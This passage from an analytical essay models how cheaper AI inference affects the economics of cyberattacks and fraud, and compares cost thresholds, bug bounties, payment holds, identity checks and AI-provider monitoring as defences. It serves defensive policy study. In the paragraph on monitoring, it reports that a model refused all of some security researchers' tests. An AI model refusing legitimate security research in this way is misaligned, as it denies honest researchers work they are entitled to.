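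Making the number of attempts in a threat model depend on price would help, but multiplying attempts by a fixed success rate and a fixed loss per success would then exaggerate the damage. Suppose 100 attackers make 50 attempts each, 2 per cent succeed, and each success does $20,000 of damage, for a total of $2 million. If a price cut leads to 50 per cent more attempts, multiplication gives $3 million. But attackers had skipped the extra attempts because they weren't worth making at the old price. If 1 per cent of those succeed and each success does $4,000 of damage, they add only $100,000.

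The researchers' definition of "target uplift" also fits a rise in ability better than a fall in price. It covers attacks on larger, more valuable and better defended victims, but cheap inference should also lead attackers to smaller ones.

Gervais and Zhou include cost in their model of attacks on smart contracts. They multiply the share of contracts with a flaw by the chance that the analysis finishes in time, the chance that the exploit works and the revenue, then subtract the cost of the analysis. That cost includes $3 per contract for computing other than tokens. Tokens for the cheapest model averaged $0.03 per contract, so a tenfold fall in token prices would lower the total by about 1 per cent. The approach works well for smart contracts because researchers can measure nearly every term in simulation, but nobody has comparable figures for ransomware or romance scams.

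### Should danger thresholds name a cost?

AI companies typically manage these risks with capability thresholds. If tests show that a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the company adds certain safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* criticises this practice because it doesn't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

A threshold based only on ability also leaves out cost. A model that can write a working browser exploit for $100,000 and one that can do it for $100 would both meet the threshold, but far more people could afford to use the second.

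The argument for naming a cost is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer can't add safeguards after release. Suppose a model can produce an exploit for $10,000 at release. At the usual rate of decline, the same ability will cost $1,000 to $2,000 a year later and $100 to $400 the year after that. Newer models will account for much of that fall, but people who keep the old one will also benefit from cheaper hardware and better software. A cost threshold should therefore apply to the expected cost for as long as people will use the ability, not only the cost on release day.

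There are good objections to using a cost threshold. Offenders often don't pay the list price. A company could stay below the threshold by raising its prices or testing with a small budget, even if a thief with a stolen account could do just as much harm with the model. And cost offers little protection against attackers who need to succeed only once, such as a state that wants to shut down a power grid.

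A threshold based on what a model can do is therefore the better choice for catastrophic attacks. For crimes that pay only after hundreds of attempts, developers could test each model at several budgets and report the cost per success, including the cost of any human work. That would show whether a model scored low because it can't do the task or because the test budget was too small.

### Do defenders gain as much from cheap AI?

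Defenders can buy the same models, so cheaper inference doesn't have to favour crime. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, nevertheless expect attackers to gain more in the short term. In their model, a system is worth *V*, the attacker spends *C*<sub>A</sub>, the defender spends *C*<sub>D</sub>, and the attack succeeds with probability *p*:

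attacker's expected payoff = *pV* − *C*<sub>A</sub>

defender's expected payoff = −*pV* − *C*<sub>D</sub>

An attack is worthwhile if its chance of success, *p*, is greater than its cost divided by the system's value, *C*<sub>A</sub>/*V*. Guo and colleagues assume that an undefended system loses its whole value, so a defence that costs *C*<sub>D</sub> is worthwhile only if *p* is less than 1 − *C*<sub>D</sub>/*V*. If the system is worth $100,000, the attack costs $1,000 and the defence costs $20,000, the attacker needs a chance of success above 1 per cent, and the defender gives up if that chance exceeds 80 per cent.

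If an extra dollar spent on attack raises *p* by more than an extra dollar spent on defence lowers it, attacks will succeed more often when both sides spend more. Guo and colleagues expect this at first, partly because an attacker can retry after a mistake. Missed attacks and false alarms both hurt a defender, who also has to test a fix before installing it. Hospital systems take an average of 471 days to deploy fixes. In the long run, Guo and colleagues think the balance could move towards defenders as AI helps them write safer software.

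These reasons are sensible, but none of them measures what a dollar buys attackers or defenders. The warning that defenders may give up is weaker, because most undefended systems don't lose everything. Suppose an undefended $100,000 system has a 30 per cent chance of a total loss. A $20,000 defence is then worth buying only if it cuts that chance to below 10 per cent. If cheaper attacks raise the undefended risk to 60 per cent, the same defence only has to cut it to below 40 per cent. So cheaper attacks can also lead people to buy more protection, as Ehrlich's theory predicts. The model also leaves out defences that many people share. A browser company can spend far more on a fix than any one user could, because the fix protects all its users.

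Gervais and Zhou measure the attackers' advantage as a tenfold gap between attackers' and defenders' break-even points. They assume that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, and that both sides use the same agent, pay $3 per scan and have an equal chance of finding the flaw first. The attacker keeps everything, while the defender is an outsider who receives a 10 per cent bug bounty. The bounty therefore accounts for the entire gap, as the table shows by varying the assumptions.

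| Assumption | Attacker breaks even at | Defender breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Scan costs $1.22, as in Xiao and colleagues' search | $2,440 | $24,400 |
| Scan costs $0.30 | $600 | $6,000 |
| Bounty of 50 per cent | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| The owner scans and protects the full value | $6,000 | $6,000 |

Cheaper scanning makes smaller contracts worth a bounty hunter's time, but a theft still pays ten times as much as a bounty. Attackers therefore have more money to reinvest. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, and a $10,000 bounty for about 3,300.

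An owner has as much reason to scan as a thief does. An owner who scans before launch, when there is no rival to race, breaks even at $3,000. Owners can also use the same tools. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025) notes that a working exploit confirms that a flaw is real and helps show how serious it is. The gap in Gervais and Zhou's model is therefore a reason for larger bounties and checks by owners, not evidence that AI inherently favours attackers.

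Owners have to act quickly. A defender using o3-pro, the best model in Gervais and Zhou's tests, would have beaten the eventual thief in 46.5 per cent of cases by starting at once, 27 per cent after a day's delay and 21 per cent after a week's. The paper's headline comparison, from 86–89 per cent down to 6–21 per cent, overstates the effect of delay because only the second range counts the agent's own failures. Owners can also slow the thief down. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* recommends pause switches, enforced waiting periods and limits on how much money a new contract can hold, but gives no evidence of how well they work.

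### What would make a crime unprofitable?

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest judging defences by the costs they impose on attackers. The profit formula allows a rough comparison. In the earlier example, an offender makes 100,000 attempts at one cent each, takes $1,500 from each of ten victims, has $2,000 in other costs and earns $12,000. The table shows how strong each defence would have to be, on its own, to eliminate that profit.

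| Defence | Term it changes | Change needed | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment holds | Conversion rate | Stop 80% of the payments | Delayed payments |
| Faster patching | Conversion rate | Fix 80% of vulnerable systems before the attack | Testing and downtime |
| Identity checks | Cost of cashing out | Add $1,200 per victim | Lost privacy and wrongly refused accounts |
| Monitoring by AI providers | Cost per attempt | Raise it from 1 cent to 13 cents | Refused requests and closed accounts |
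| Prosecution | Expected punishment | Add 60 percentage points to the chance of a $20,000 punishment | Taxes and some loss of privacy |

If inference became ten times cheaper, a bank would have to stop 86 per cent of the payments instead of 80 per cent, while AI providers would have to raise the cost per attempt 130-fold instead of 13-fold. Cheaper tokens therefore weaken defences that stop payments much less than defences that raise the cost of using AI.

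Payment holds delay many honest payments for each fraud they stop, because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month, 100 of them fraudulent, and a check stops 70 of the frauds but also holds 0.5 per cent of honest payments. The check holds about 71 honest payments for every fraud it stops. If cheap AI increased the number of fraudulent payments tenfold, the same check would hold about seven honest payments per fraud stopped, so it would be easier to justify.

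The bank can also use cheap AI to review held payments. Paying staff $20 an hour to spend ten minutes on each one would cost about $16,900 a month. A model that reviewed them for five cents each would cost about $250, and if it correctly released 80 per cent of the honest payments, about 1,000 customers would wait instead of 5,000. Another tenfold price cut would save the bank less than $230, so banks, like fraudsters, gain much more from replacing labour than from later price cuts.

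Making banks liable for losses gives them a reason to stop fraudulent payments, though it doesn't directly reduce what a thief earns. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Banks can also hold suspicious payments for longer. Losses from scams in which victims sent the money themselves still rose in 2025, the first full year under these rules, but there is no comparison group to show how high losses would have been without them.

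Identity checks work best at the point where money moves. Google's phone verification added about 47 cents to the price of a fraudulent account, far below the $1,200 per victim in the table. Checks on bank accounts could add a cost closer to that figure, because each account can move only a limited amount before the bank closes it. Stronger checks helped reduce online card fraud in France and Australia. But strict checks can drive away genuine customers, including people who don't have the right documents.

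Monitoring by AI providers does little against a cheap crime unless they ban the offender many times. If each ban costs the offender $220, as in the earlier example, the provider would have to impose 55 bans during one campaign to offset the $12,000. Monitoring is more useful against long agent runs, which leave more evidence and are harder to move to a weaker model. It also hinders honest security researchers, as Kassianik and colleagues found when Claude Fable 5 refused all of their tests.

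Faster patching is the clearest improvement, because AI won't become expensive again. At the usual rate of decline, an exploit that cost $1,000 on the day the fix was released, like those in Epoch AI's Firefox test, would cost between $51 and $125 after 471 days. But a hospital that takes that long to install the fix is already exposed at $1,000, so installing it sooner would protect the hospital more than any change in token prices. AI can help write and test fixes, but hospitals also have to schedule downtime and check that medical equipment still works.

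Prosecution looks weak in the table because few offenders face anything close to a 60 per cent chance of punishment, and those who work from another country may face almost no chance of it. Arrests can still be worthwhile when they remove someone many other offenders depend on, such as a large money launderer.

Defenders can combine these measures, so none has to be sufficient on its own. If payment checks stop half of the payments and identity checks add $600 to the cost of cashing out each remaining one, the offender's profit falls from $12,000 to $1,500.
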